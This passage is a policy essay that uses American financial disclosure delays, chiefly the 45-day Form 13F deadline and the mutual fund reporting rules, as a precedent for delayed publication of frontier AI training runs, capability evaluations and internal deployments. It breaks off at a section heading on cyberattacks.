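# Financial disclosure delays as a precedent for delayed publication of frontier AI training runs and capability evaluations

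## What are disclosure delays, and what would AI developers be delaying?

A disclosure delay is the time a rule allows between an event and its publication. Financial regulation has many. The best-known American one applies to Form 13F, on which large investors such as banks, insurers and pension funds must list their holdings of US-listed shares each quarter. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, gives them 45 days after the quarter ends to file it, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026).

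The delay matters to investors because a fund that reveals its holdings too soon lets other traders profit from the research it paid for, sometimes at the fund's expense. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may have a similar worry. Governments and the public want to know when these companies are building a new model and whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, but competitors would also be very interested in that information.

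A delay might ease the conflict in AI too, though the comparison is only an analogy. Legislators and regulators wrote the financial rules for share portfolios, and a laboratory's new model is a different kind of secret.

### The event, the report and the publication

Any disclosure rule has to put three events in order: the activity being disclosed, such as a fund buying shares, the firm's report to the authority, and the release of that report to the public. The regulator deadline is the latest time by which the firm must report to the authority, and the publication deadline is the latest time by which the public can read the report. On Form 13F the two normally coincide because the filing itself is public, but a rule could set a later deadline for publication.

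A proposal that the SEC published in February 2026 pulls them apart. It concerns Form N-PORT, on which mutual funds and many exchange-traded funds report their complete portfolios. Under the SEC's *Form N–PORT Reporting* (2026), a fund would report its holdings to the agency for every month, within 45 days of the month's end. The SEC would publish only the report for the third month of each quarter, and only 60 days after the quarter's end. The agency gives the example of a fund that makes an investment on 1 January and whose quarter ends on 31 March. In an ordinary year the dates would fall like this:

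| Date | What happens | Who knows of the investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The fund buys the shares | The fund |
| 17 March | The fund's January report is due | The fund and the SEC |
| 15 May | The fund's March report is due | The fund and the SEC |
| 30 May | The SEC publishes the March report | Everyone |

The SEC would learn of the purchase within 75 days and the public after 149 days. If the fund sold the shares again before 31 March, the public would never see them on this form, because the SEC would keep the January and February reports confidential.

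The deadline for reporting to the SEC and the deadline for publication raise different concerns. The SEC wants reports early because it uses them to choose which funds to examine and, when markets are in trouble, to work out who is exposed. Fund companies told the agency that 30 days was too little time to gather and check the data, especially for funds with complex strategies or assets that are hard to value. Concern about what other traders might do with the data applies mainly to the publication deadline.

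Filing early with the regulator still carries some risk. A thief who broke into the agency's computers could gain more from fresher data, and the SEC counts this among the drawbacks of early filing.

### Front-running and free-riding

Other traders can use a fund's holdings against it in two ways, and both terms recur throughout the debate.

Front-running means trading ahead of another investor's unfinished purchase or sale, so that the investor gets a worse price. Suppose a fund wants two million shares of a small company and has bought one million so far. A trader who learns this can guess that the fund will keep buying. The trader can then buy shares before the fund does and sell them to it at a higher price, without having to judge whether the company is any good.

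Free-riding means copying the result of someone else's research without paying for it. Here the trader works out the strategy behind the fund's finished portfolio and adopts it, getting for free the investment ideas that the fund's shareholders paid a manager to find. The SEC is concerned that managers will then spend less on research, and that share prices will become less accurate as a result. The fund industry often calls both practices "predatory trading". Its trade association, the Investment Company Institute (2026), used that phrase in an April letter supporting the return to less frequent publication.

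To prevent front-running, a delay only has to last until the fund has bought its second million shares, after which there is nothing left to front-run. Preventing copying may take a much longer delay, because copying stays worthwhile for as long as the idea still makes money.

### What happens in the life of an AI model

The equivalent facts in AI come into being one after another, over many months, and some of them exist before the model does.

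A training run is the computation that produces a model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust as they process huge quantities of text and other data. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model its general knowledge. Later stages shape its behavior and improve particular skills. Developers measure the processing required, called compute, in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

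Outsiders care about compute because a developer can estimate it in advance and because it gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be, based on regularities called scaling laws. Lawmakers therefore often use compute thresholds, measured in FLOP, to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds imperfect but often necessary.

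Before a run starts, the developer already knows a good deal. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company could report at that point:

- the expected start and end dates, and the expected compute;
- a description of the training data, for example whether it includes biological sequences;
- how capable and how risky the company expects the model to be;
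- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and how the company protects it;
- who will test the model, and how many weeks they will have.

None of this requires new research by the company, since nobody starts such an expensive computation without a plan. But much of the information is a forecast, because runs can produce surprises and the developer learns the actual dates and compute only when the run ends.

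Sometimes a developer voluntarily publishes such a fact where any competitor can read it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. The delay was mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

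A capability evaluation tests which tasks a model can do, including dangerous ones. The developer might measure how well the model finds and exploits flaws in software, or how much of an AI researcher's work it can do alone. Testing can begin on unfinished versions during training and usually continues afterward. Even if a company expected a model to be good at hacking, its score on the evaluation is new information.

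Outsiders can see little of the next stage. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. According to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, the models behind the major chatbots each spend months inside the company for safety testing, evaluation and refinement before the public can use them. Staff may also use them in their work during that time. A model that speeds up research gives the company an advantage while competitors can't buy access to it.

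Some researchers count a system as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count any model that carries out "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can also use it. The choice of definition affects which models a rule would cover, since a laboratory may well do its most sensitive work with a model that is already on sale.

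When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's test results, safeguards and expected uses, and sometimes the company's internal controls. Many of the facts above are first published there. If no law or promise requires earlier disclosure, the delay lasts until the company releases the model, and it may never end for a model that stays inside the company.

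These stages overlap. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic said its staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of development, and that the company published test results for the model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it. They also point out that developers keep retraining and redeploying their internal systems, so there are few natural dates on which to report. Funds can report as of the end of each quarter, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a reportable event for an AI developer.

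### The same two dangers, with laboratories in place of traders

In the AI counterpart of front-running, a rival learns of an unfinished training run and when it should end. The rival could then reserve chips that the first company will need, or rush out its own model a few weeks earlier. Belfield raises the second possibility when discussing training dates, noting that companies could fear competitors would change their release plans to beat them. Charnock and colleagues likewise list early knowledge of a new pretraining run among the sensitive information a disclosure might reveal. They add a danger with no obvious parallel in a fund's accounts. If a company reports that it has shifted much of its compute to internal research, others may feel they have to speed up their own, and the public then bears some of the harm from the race.

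To free-ride, a rival needs to know what worked, such as a source of data that nobody else had thought of, or the point in training where an older model helps build its successor. The rival can then adopt the method and skip the failed experiments that led to it.

Most facts a developer might report mainly risk exposing either its timing or its techniques. A training run's start date or FLOP count reveals much more about timing than technique, while a detailed account of the data reveals more about technique. Evaluation results are harder to classify, because a high score shows competitors that a capability is possible, which may be enough to redirect their research, but doesn't show them how to achieve it.

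According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies have an incentive to publish evaluation results because these make their products look more capable than their competitors'. A developer free to choose would presumably publish flattering results quickly and hold back alarming ones, so a rule on delays would have to address hasty publication as well as secrecy.

In the November essay, Amodei argued that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The 45 days allowed for Form 13F are three days longer than that.

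### Who wants to know, and how soon

In finance, Congress created the Form 13F programme in 1975 to give the public more information about institutional holdings. SEC staff explain that Congress believed this would raise investors' confidence in the markets. Investors, issuers (the companies whose shares the institutions hold) and other market participants now use the information, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *13F rulemaking petition*. An investor may want to check what a fund does with her money, and an issuer wants to know who owns its shares.

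In AI, the list of people who need the information is longer, and they need different things at different times. Belfield suggests that government testing institutes could use a run's end date to have staff free when the model is ready, and that national cyber agencies could help guard the cluster during the run. A confidential report would be enough for both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, test and use most advanced models, especially those kept inside the company, which makes the systems harder to study. Publication would still help researchers if it came late. Customers and investors use published scores to choose between products, so they need the scores by the time they choose.

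Belfield argues that schools, universities and job centres could also prepare if they knew a powerful model was coming. A publication delay is a real loss for them, because they are not regulators and can hardly prepare for a model if the news arrives after its release.

Belfield would handle commercial secrecy by giving some facts to everyone and fuller detail to "trusted actors" such as home governments. The financial rules also set a date for telling the wider audience. Charnock and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that a developer could first tell auditors and regulators how its internal models are related to the ones it sells, and tell the public "after a short delay", though they do not specify its length. For details of compute that might set off a race, they propose confidential reporting and give no date for publication.

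## How does the 45-day rule on institutional holdings work?

Section 13(f) of the Securities Exchange Act, one of the main laws on American share trading, requires large investment managers to report their holdings and the SEC to publish them. Congress left the deadline to the SEC, which chose 45 days in 1978 for reasons that had little to do with protecting research.

### Where the 45 days came from

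In 1968 Congress told the SEC to study how institutions buy, hold and sell shares. The agency reported gaps in the available information in 1971 and asked for the power to require regular reports. Congress granted that power in the *Securities Acts Amendments of 1975*, whose opening lines list the "collection and public dissemination" of institutions' holdings among its aims.

When the SEC adopted its first rule on institutional holdings in June 1978, it explained that Congress wanted a central store of past and current data on institutional investing, so that people could study how institutions influence the markets and what public policy should do about it. Putting one agency in charge would also make reporting standards uniform.

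According to *Why Do Institutions Delay Reporting Their Shareholdings?* (Christoffersen, Danesh and Musto, 2018), Lemke and Lind observed in 1987 that the commentary published with the rule focused on the value of a historical record to regulators and contained little about traders planning their next trades. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that the regulators may have meant the 45-day gap to make the filings nearly useless for live trading.

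The SEC itself gave administrative reasons for the deadline. In March 1977 it had proposed that managers report every quarter, within 30 days. It received about 70 letters in response, mostly from firms that would have to report, and a number of the writers called 30 days an undue burden. Certain institutions with more than 5 percent of a company's shares also had to file a separate form, Schedule 13G, and the SEC wanted them to be able to attach pages from Form 13F to it. It therefore gave both forms the same deadline, 45 days after the end of the year, and for the time being required only one Form 13F a year.

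Neither reason concerns copying or front-running, so it would be a mistake to cite the 45 days as a period that regulators calculated to prevent either one. The part of Section 13(f) that Congress designed to protect a fund's trading is an exception that lets the SEC keep particular holdings confidential on request. In explaining that exception, a Senate committee wrote in 1975 that disclosing an ongoing investment strategy "would impede competition and could cause increased volatility in the market place", a passage that the SEC (1998) later quoted in a letter to managers.

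Early in 1979 the SEC replaced the annual report with quarterly reports but kept the 45-day deadline, which it had originally matched to an annual form. Some letter writers had argued that quarterly data would help brokers arrange trades in large blocks of shares, and that companies would find a yearly list of their shareholders out of date almost immediately.

In those days the information also spread slowly after filing. Managers sent in five paper copies, and anyone could read one at the SEC's reference room in Washington. The agency planned to publish lists of which institutions held which companies' shares about 60 days later. In 1999 it adopted rules requiring managers to file through EDGAR, its online database. The 2024 petition to shorten the deadline, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, cites 289 million downloads of the form between 2003 and June 2017.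 The deadline has stayed the same while copying from the filings has become much easier.

### Who files, and what the form leaves out

A manager has to file if the US-listed shares under its control were worth at least $100 million on the last trading day of any month in the year. The SEC's instructions then require reports for the final quarter of that year and the first three quarters of the next. A manager that first passes $100 million at the end of January 2026 therefore doesn't have to file until February 2027, about a year later, although the delay is usually described as 45 days.

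The threshold has not changed since 1975, although the stock market has grown enormously. In 2020 the SEC's *Reporting Threshold for Institutional Investment Managers* proposed raising it to $3.5 billion, which would have exempted almost 90 percent of filers. The petition cites a Goldman Sachs analysis, which found that 99 percent of the 2,262 comment letters sent by the deadline opposed the idea. Even the Investment Adviser Association thought $3.5 billion too high, though many investment advisers would no longer have had to file. Its *Comments on SEC Form 13F Proposal* suggested $500 million, partly because some of the association's members valued the reports. The SEC never adopted the change. The statute lets the SEC lower the threshold to as little as $10 million, but the petitioners argue that only Congress can raise it.

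For each holding, the form shows the company, the number of shares, their market value at the end of the quarter, and who makes the investment and voting decisions. It covers long positions (securities the manager owns) and some options. It leaves out short positions, in which a trader sells borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall. It also leaves out swaps, contracts that can pay out when a share price moves even if the manager owns no shares. If a manager owns a million shares in an airline and has an equally large short position against them, its Form 13F shows only the shares it owns, so a reader would think the manager expects the price to rise.

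The form also shows only what a manager holds on a single day. If a manager buys a share in January and sells it in March, neither trade ever appears. The manager doesn't have to give the date or price of a purchase, so a reader who compares two successive forms can tell only that the holding grew at some point in between.

A report becomes public as soon as the manager files it, unless the SEC has approved the manager's request for confidential treatment (HSF Kramer, 2020). Many managers file before the deadline. Christoffersen and colleagues found an average delay of 37 days in filings from 1999 to 2012, though 30 percent of filers took the full 45 days or longer. When the 45th day is not a business day, the deadline moves to the next business day. Some managers don't file at all. The SEC announced charges against 11 of them in September 2024, and nine agreed to pay more than $3.4 million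 in total, according to Ervine's *Form 13F* (2024).

### How old the news is when it comes out

The 45 days run from the end of the quarter, so the delay between a trade and its disclosure depends on when in the quarter the manager traded. Reports for the first quarter of 2026 were due by 15 May. If a fund bought a share on 2 January and held it, the public might not learn of the purchase for 133 days. If it bought on 30 March, the wait was at most 46 days.

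If the fund had waited two more days and bought on 1 April, the purchase would have fallen into the next quarter, and the disclosure deadline would have been 14 August, 135 days after the purchase. A manager who wants to keep purchases undisclosed for as long as possible therefore has some reason to start buying early in a quarter.

The quarterly timetable accounts for most of the delay in the longest cases. Even if managers had to file on the last day of the quarter, the 2 January purchase would have stayed hidden for 88 days. The SEC can shorten the 45 days on its own authority, but it can't require monthly reports, because the statute rules out reporting periods shorter than a quarter.

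### What the delay is worth to a fund

Suppose a fund wants 3 million shares of a company and buys 50,000 a day, since larger orders would push up the price. By the end of the quarter it has 2 million, so it needs another 20 trading days to buy the rest.

Now suppose that the shares cost $50 and that news of the fund's buying lifts the price by 2 percent, or $1. Every share that the fund has yet to buy then costs it $1 more. The total depends on how much of the purchase remains when the report comes out:

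| When the public learns of the holding | Shares still to buy | Extra cost to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the quarter | 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 trading days later | 900,000 | $900,000 |
| 5 trading days later | 750,000 | $750,000 |
| 45 days later (about 31 trading days) | 0 | $0 |

With the full 45 days, the fund finishes with about two weeks to spare and the cost disappears. In this example, the 30-day delay the SEC first proposed in 1977 would also have been just about enough.

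The 2 percent is only an assumption. The true figure might be close to zero for a very large company whose shares trade in the tens of millions each day, and it could be much higher for a small company. The cost also depends on the size of the order. If the fund wanted 4 million shares and had 2 million at the end of the quarter, it would still need 450,000 when the 45 days ran out, and the news would cost it $450,000.

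The 45-day delay doesn't stop other investors from copying the fund. On the day of publication, they can read that it held 2 million shares at the end of the quarter and buy some themselves. If the fund's analysts think the company is worth $70 a share and the price is still only $51, an imitator can get most of the benefit of their work. Studies of copying examine how often imitators actually profit after 45 days.

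### Keeping a holding secret for longer

The fund with 450,000 shares left to buy can ask the SEC for confidential treatment. It would file the rest of its portfolio on time, leave this holding off the public form, and report it separately to the SEC with its reasons.

The SEC accepts such requests for only a few kinds of holding. The most important is an ongoing program of buying or selling. Two others are open risk arbitrage positions, which are typically bets on whether a takeover will go through, and block positioning, in which a dealer takes a large block of shares onto its own books to help a client trade. The agency must also keep individuals' personal holdings confidential, whatever the strategy behind them.

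Managers tested the limits of the exception from the start. Some early requests were "broad in scope and conclusory in nature", as the agency complained in the SEC's *Requests for Confidential Treatment of Information Filed by Institutional Investment Managers* (1979), and it responded by spelling out what an application must contain. Nearly twenty years later its staff were still worried that managers expected approval as a matter of course. Their 1998 letter says that a manager with an unfinished program has to show four things:

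- it has a specific program with a definite objective, and can point to trades it made during the quarter;
- the program was still going both at the end of the quarter and on the day of filing;
- the public could work out the strategy from the holding;
- publication would probably do substantial harm to the manager's competitive position.

The second condition excludes the fund if it has bought all of its 3 million shares by the filing date, even if it fears imitators, because it no longer has a buying program to protect. The last condition is hard to meet for a small stake in a widely held company, since disclosure would barely move the price. A manager also can't get confidential treatment for plans it has already made public.

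The 1998 wording on harm is out of date, because the SEC (2022) amended the instructions for these requests in light of a Supreme Court decision. The amendments changed what harm a manager must show and how long it may ask to keep its holdings secret.

The 1998 letter sets no standard period of secrecy. The manager proposes one and must justify it based on the investment strategy, and it should last only as long as the manager needs to carry out that strategy. Afterwards the manager publicly discloses the omitted holding in an amended filing.

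If the SEC denies an application, the manager must report the holding on the public form. The staff warned in 1998 that they would stop asking managers for missing details and would deny incomplete applications. In practice, a delayed decision could have the same effect as an approval. According to the petition, the SEC's inspector general found in 2010 that some managers had never received a decision and so had kept their holdings secret for more than a year. Others had received approval although their applications did not meet the criteria.

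Keeping one holding secret can also mislead people who read the rest of the form, because a holding that the manager has left out looks the same as one it has sold. In August 1997, newspapers wrongly reported that a manager had sold all its shares in a company, apparently based on a Form 13F, and the company's share price fell sharply for a time. Later articles attributed the confusion to the confidentiality rules, and one headline cited in the staff's letter names the investor Warren Buffett and the bank Wells Fargo. According to the SEC's staff, the form introduced in January 2023 has a checkbox to make it clearer that a manager is requesting confidential treatment.

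### The dispute over the deadline

The companies whose shares the funds hold have long wanted faster reports. In February 2013 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange and two associations, one of corporate secretaries and one of investor relations officers, petitioned the SEC to cut the 45 days to two business days. Companies wanted to know whom to contact about corporate governance, which is difficult when institutions trade in and out of their shares so quickly. Lane, Moloney and Ising (2013), in *SEC Petitioned for Rulemaking to Accelerate 13F Filing Deadline*, report that the petitioners expected fund managers to object to revealing their trading plans, and said such complaints only showed how the existing rule favored large funds over everyone else in the market.

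The managers replied through their trade associations, the Investment Adviser Association and the Investment Company Institute. Vanguard, a fund company, also sent a letter. Davis Polk's *Investment Advisers and Investment Companies Oppose Rulemaking Petition to Shorten 13F Filing* summarizes their argument that earlier publication would encourage free-riding and front-running, and that the most exposed funds would be large ones with few holdings and those that deal in thinly traded shares. Vanguard argued that the change would benefit hedge funds and short-term speculators at the expense of people saving through mutual funds.

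The managers also had practical objections. The Investment Adviser Association called a two-day deadline "virtually impossible in practice", because a firm first has to reconcile its trades and settle on one value for any security that different parts of the firm have priced differently. It also predicted a drastic rise in requests for confidential treatment, perhaps by thousands each quarter. This objection is serious because the SEC had already had trouble answering such requests.

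Both associations also argued that Congress had wanted uniform standards and a central database, and had never meant Form 13F to help companies identify their shareholders. The SEC's 1978 explanation largely supports them about Congress's intent. But even then the agency asked how best to get the data to companies and investors, and it justified any burden on competition by the benefit to investors. Funds have since come to rely on the data too. In 2020 the Investment Company Institute itself called Form 13F a "critical source" for closed-end funds that want to know who owns their shares.

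The SEC did not shorten the deadline, and in April 2024 the New York Stock Exchange and the same two associations asked again, this time for five business days. The SEC had recently chosen that deadline for Schedule 13D, the form for investors who pass 5 percent of a company and may seek to influence it. The petitioners still thought two days was feasible but considered five a reasonable first step. Their main worry was activist investors, who buy a stake to press for changes. An activist can buy 4.99 percent of a company on 2 January and not disclose the stake until 15 May, by which time it may be ready for a public fight.

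The petitioners made a good case that managers no longer need 45 days to prepare the form. In 1979 a share trade took five business days to settle, and by the end of May 2024 it took one. One firm that prepares the filings told the SEC that it charged $125 a quarter.

Their answer on front-running is weaker. They argued that most managers can arrange to finish their trades within a quarter, and they cited an analysis of 5,262 forms for the first quarter of 2020, which found that 44 percent arrived at least a week before the deadline. The analyst reasoned that if managers feared copying or front-running, they would all wait until the last day. But early filers may have had no unfinished purchases that quarter. The figure is also weak evidence about the other 56 percent, which would include any fund halfway through a large order.

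A deadline of five business days would also shorten the wait proportionally more for purchases made late in the quarter. The report for the first quarter of 2026 would have come out around 7 April. The public would then have learned of a purchase made on 2 January after 95 days instead of 133, and of one made on 30 March after 8 days instead of 46. In both cases, the companies would have had about 38 more days' notice. A fund would have lost the most if it was still buying in early April. For example, the last quarter of the 3-million-share order would have cost about $750,000 more.

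The petitioners also proposed a compromise on confidential treatment. If the SEC let a manager hide a stake of more than, say, 1 percent of a company's shares, SEC staff would privately tell the company. The company would have to keep the information confidential and could use it only to engage with the investor. Managers trying to buy quietly would probably dislike this, since the company's leaders are often the people they most want to keep from finding out.

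In July 2021 a House committee approved a bill that would have allowed the SEC to require monthly reports, but the Senate did not take it up.

In late 2026, managers still report quarterly, above the same $100 million threshold and within the same 45 days. The SEC has no duty to act on a petition, and K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) describes its program for advisers and funds, published that summer, as a deregulatory road map. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the program includes a proposal to make it cheaper for managers to report short positions, which they do under a separate rule. With those priorities, the SEC seems unlikely to shorten the Form 13F deadline to a week.

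## How do other financial rules delay publication?

American financial rules delay publication by anywhere from 15 minutes to about two years, and regulators never publish some information in a form that identifies the firm. Rule-writers also had to decide whether a regulator should see the information before the public, how much detail to release, and when a firm may have more time. Mutual funds are the best example for examining each decision separately, because the SEC has changed their deadlines several times and explained its reasons at length.

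### The mutual fund report and its two deadlines

According to the SEC, 12,668 funds with about $32 trillion in assets had to report their portfolios on Form N-PORT at the end of 2024. Under the rule in force, a fund files its reports for all three months of a fiscal quarter together, within 60 days of the quarter's end. The third month's report becomes public on filing, and the other two stay confidential. The fund must also complete its records for each month within 30 days of the month's end, in case SEC staff ask to see them.

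The SEC has changed its position on the deadline more than once. When it adopted the form in 2016, it set the deadline at 30 days after the end of each month. In 2019 it switched to the quarterly schedule. In August 2024 it voted to return to the 30-day deadline and, for the first time, to publish every month's report, 60 days after the month ends.

Those amendments have never taken effect. An industry group, the Registered Funds Association, challenged them in a federal appeals court in October 2024. In January 2025 President Trump told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. The SEC then delayed the amendments until November 2027 for larger fund groups and May 2028 for smaller ones.

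The February 2026 proposal is a compromise in which funds would report every month, within 45 days, but publication would stay quarterly. It was still pending in early December, so funds continue to follow the 2019 schedule.

The case for faster reports comes largely from March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic shook the markets. The newest portfolios available to SEC staff dated from between October and December 2019. Reports showing what funds held during the turmoil were not due until June, and some not until the end of July. When it adopted the 2024 amendments, the SEC explained that in a crisis its staff need to know whether a few funds are in trouble or many. The answer could determine whether the agency lets the whole industry suspend withdrawals or just contacts a handful of funds. The March 2020 portfolios would have arrived by the end of April under the 2024 deadline, and by 15 May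 under the one proposed in 2026.

The SEC estimates that its data would be about a month and a half old under the proposal, compared with about a month under the 2024 amendments and up to five months under the rule in force. These figures overstate the gap a little, because five months is a maximum and the other two measure the data's age on the day a report arrives. Just before the next report arrived, the newest data would be about two months old under the 2024 amendments and two and a half months old under the proposal.

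The extra 15 days would sometimes make no difference. In the SEC's example, if a crisis began in mid-December, its staff would be working from October portfolios whether the deadline for monthly reports was 30 or 45 days. If the crisis began at the end of December, they would have November's portfolios with the 30-day deadline but only October's with the 45-day deadline.

Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who voted against the 2024 amendments, doubted that even 30 days would help much. Her dissent, *Too Short to Report*, pointed out that a shock like Russia's invasion of Ukraine hits the market immediately, so staff will have to contact funds directly whatever the deadline. Funds already have the monthly data, and the SEC can ask for it. The majority answered that staff need recent reports from all funds to know which ones to ask. But an old report can also narrow the search, since a fund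 that owned Russian bonds in December probably still owned some in February. Peirce also asked why the SEC had not chosen 45 days, the deadline it proposed 18 months later.

### How often the public sees a portfolio

The SEC's 2024 amendments and 2026 proposal both set a 60-day publication delay, but the amendments called for publishing 12 portfolios a year and the proposal called for four.

In 2024 the majority thought that 60 days protected funds well enough. A fund that started buying on the last day of a month would have two months to finish before anyone could read about it, and one that started on the first day would have nearly three. Many funds were also already posting their holdings every month, often after 30 days, which the majority took as a sign that they did not much fear the consequences. Peirce disagreed, since other funds refuse to post monthly, and for them the harm presumably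 outweighs the benefits. One of them, the fund manager Dodge & Cox, told the SEC that it tries not to be in the middle of buying a new investment on the dates when it has to disclose its portfolio, which would be harder if those dates came every month.

In 2026 the SEC gave these objections more weight. It noted that funds with a few large positions sometimes need more than 60 days to buy or sell them. With quarterly publication, a fund that starts buying the day after a quarter ends has about five months before the public learns of it, compared with about three under the 2024 amendments.

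Waiting longer does less to prevent copying. A trader who wants to reconstruct a manager's method can learn more from 12 portfolios a year than from four, even if all of them are old. The SEC considered publishing every month's portfolio after a longer delay, such as 90 days. It concluded that this would help funds finish their trades in secret but would be less effective at hiding their overall strategy. (In two places the agency writes that monthly publication would quadruple the data, but going from four reports a year to 12 only triples it.)

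The SEC also argues that advancing technology makes frequent publication riskier, because outsiders could use AI to combine large amounts of data, predict trades that a fund has yet to complete, and copy or front-run them. This is plausible, but the SEC offers little evidence for it. The agency cites a letter from the Investment Company Institute, asks the public for concrete examples of traders using AI this way, and says it can't quantify the effects of publishing more or less often.

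Funds have some protection on either schedule. They can leave new positions unnamed for up to a year by reporting them as "miscellaneous securities", if these make up no more than 5 percent of the portfolio. Funds don't have to apply for this, but managers who want to keep a holding off Form 13F do. The SEC also never publishes certain items for individual funds, such as how easily a fund thinks it could sell each of its investments.

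Most exchange-traded funds (ETFs) get no delay and must publish their whole portfolio on their websites every business day. At the end of 2024, 3,439 ETFs with $7.33 trillion in assets were doing so. Professional traders keep an ETF's share price close to the value of its portfolio by trading one against the other, so they need to know what the portfolio contains. As a result, an actively managed ETF usually has to reveal its holdings every day, while a mutual fund with the same strategy can keep them secret for up to five months.

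### Stakes of more than 5 percent

An investor who owns more than 5 percent of a public company's shares and may seek to influence the company must disclose on Schedule 13D the size of the stake, the source of the money and any plans for the company. From 1968 the deadline was ten days after the purchase that crossed the threshold, until the SEC cut it to five business days in October 2023. An investor who passed 5 percent on Monday 2 March 2026 therefore had to file by 9 March, three days earlier than under the old rule.

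These investors get less time than funds because their secrecy costs other shareholders money. News that somebody may bid for a company or replace its management often raises the share price, and anyone who sells before the filing misses that gain. Under the old rule, the investor could keep buying for ten days after crossing 5 percent and end up with a much larger stake. Activists argued that the profit from buying at the lower price pays for their research and campaigns, which benefit all shareholders. The SEC shortened the deadline anyway, though not to the five calendar days it first proposed.

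The deadline depends on the investor's intentions as well as the size of the stake. A large institution that owns 6 percent as an ordinary investment can file the simpler Schedule 13G, and normally has 45 days after the quarter ends to do so.

### Short positions

The SEC's Rule 13f-2 would keep the names of short sellers secret permanently. Managers would have to report their monthly average short position in a listed company if it reached $10 million or 2.5 percent of the company's shares. The report would be due within 14 calendar days of the month's end, according to JD Supra's *SEC provides two-year extension on short sale reporting and securities lending compliance*. Managers would file confidentially and the SEC would publish only aggregate figures, according to Proskauer's *SEC Again Extends Short Sale and Securities Lending Rules Compliance Deadlines*. The figures for each company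 would appear about a month after the month's end.

Besides being imitated, short sellers who disclose their positions risk being forced to take a loss. They must eventually buy back the shares they sold, so traders who know of a large short position can buy first and drive up the price. The European Union nevertheless requires anyone whose net short position reaches 0.5 percent of a company's shares to disclose their name and position publicly by the next trading day.

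The American rule is not yet operating. Industry groups sued, arguing among other things that the SEC had never assessed the combined economic impact of this rule and a securities lending rule adopted the same day. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals sent both rules back to the agency, as Morgan Lewis' *Short Sale Reporting on Form SHO Compliance Date Further Extended to 2028* (2025) reports. The court left them in place because it saw a "serious possibility" that the SEC could supply the missing analysis, according to Orrick's *SEC Short Interest and Securities Lending Reporting Rules Remanded* (2025).

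The SEC then postponed the first reports on short positions to February 2028. Caroline Crenshaw, a commissioner at the time, thought the agency could have produced the analysis quickly. FindKnowDo's *SEC Delays Compliance for Short Sale and Securities Lending Rules* quotes her complaint that the SEC was instead signaling that "no one should even bother with implementation".

### Very large trades in bonds and swaps

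Suppose an insurer sells $40 million of a company's bonds to a bank that plans to resell them. If buyers know the bank has that many to sell, they will offer less. The bank would expect this and pay the insurer less. A rule that delays publication of large trades therefore protects the bank's customers as well as the bank.

In the American corporate bond market, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, delays publishing the exact size of large trades. Dealers generally have 15 minutes to report a trade, and FINRA publishes the price as soon as it receives the report. But if a trade in a highly rated bond exceeds $5 million, FINRA initially lists the size only as more than $5 million and releases the exact amount about six months later.

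For swaps, the whole trade can stay hidden for a short time. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, requires firms to report them to a data repository as soon as practical. The repository waits to publish very large trades. The delay is 15 minutes for swaps traded on a regulated platform, and can be up to 24 hours, not counting weekends and holidays, if neither side is a dealer. For the largest trades, the repository publishes only that the size is above a certain amount.

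In 2019 FINRA considered delaying publication of the largest bond trades by 48 hours, and in 2020 the CFTC considered the same delay for all large swaps. Investors objected that dealers would know about these trades two days before anyone else, and neither plan went ahead.

### Loans to banks

The Federal Reserve makes short-term loans to banks through its discount window, and it waits about two years before naming the borrowers. If depositors heard that their bank had needed such a loan, they might withdraw their money. Banks that feared this reaction might avoid borrowing when they most needed to.

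Congress set the delay in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed must publish the borrower's name, the amount, the interest rate and information about the collateral by the end of the eighth quarter after the one in which it made the loan. For loans made between January and March 2024, the deadline was 31 March 2026. The Fed's chair can release the information earlier if doing so would serve the public interest without making the lending less effective. In the meantime, the Fed publishes the total amount of its discount window lending every week.

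### Private funds

Advisers to hedge funds and other private funds report to the SEC on Form PF, which helps regulators watch for risks to the whole financial system. The public never sees an individual adviser's report, only statistics that combine many funds. Since December 2023, a large hedge fund adviser has had to report to the SEC within 72 hours if one of its funds loses 20 percent of its value over ten business days.

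In February 2024 the SEC and the CFTC adopted amendments that required more detail on Form PF, which is confidential. HedgeCo.Net's *The SEC and CFTC Pushed Amended Form PF Compliance to July 1* (2026) reports that the industry still objected out of concern for the security of information about funds' strategies.

The agencies have now postponed the amendments four times, most recently to 1 July 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026) explains that the agencies want more time to consider comments on their April 2026 proposal to modify or eliminate parts of the amendments. The proposal would also raise the filing threshold from $150 million in private fund assets to $1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net. The agencies had not adopted it when they announced the latest postponement on 31 August.

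### Cyberattacks

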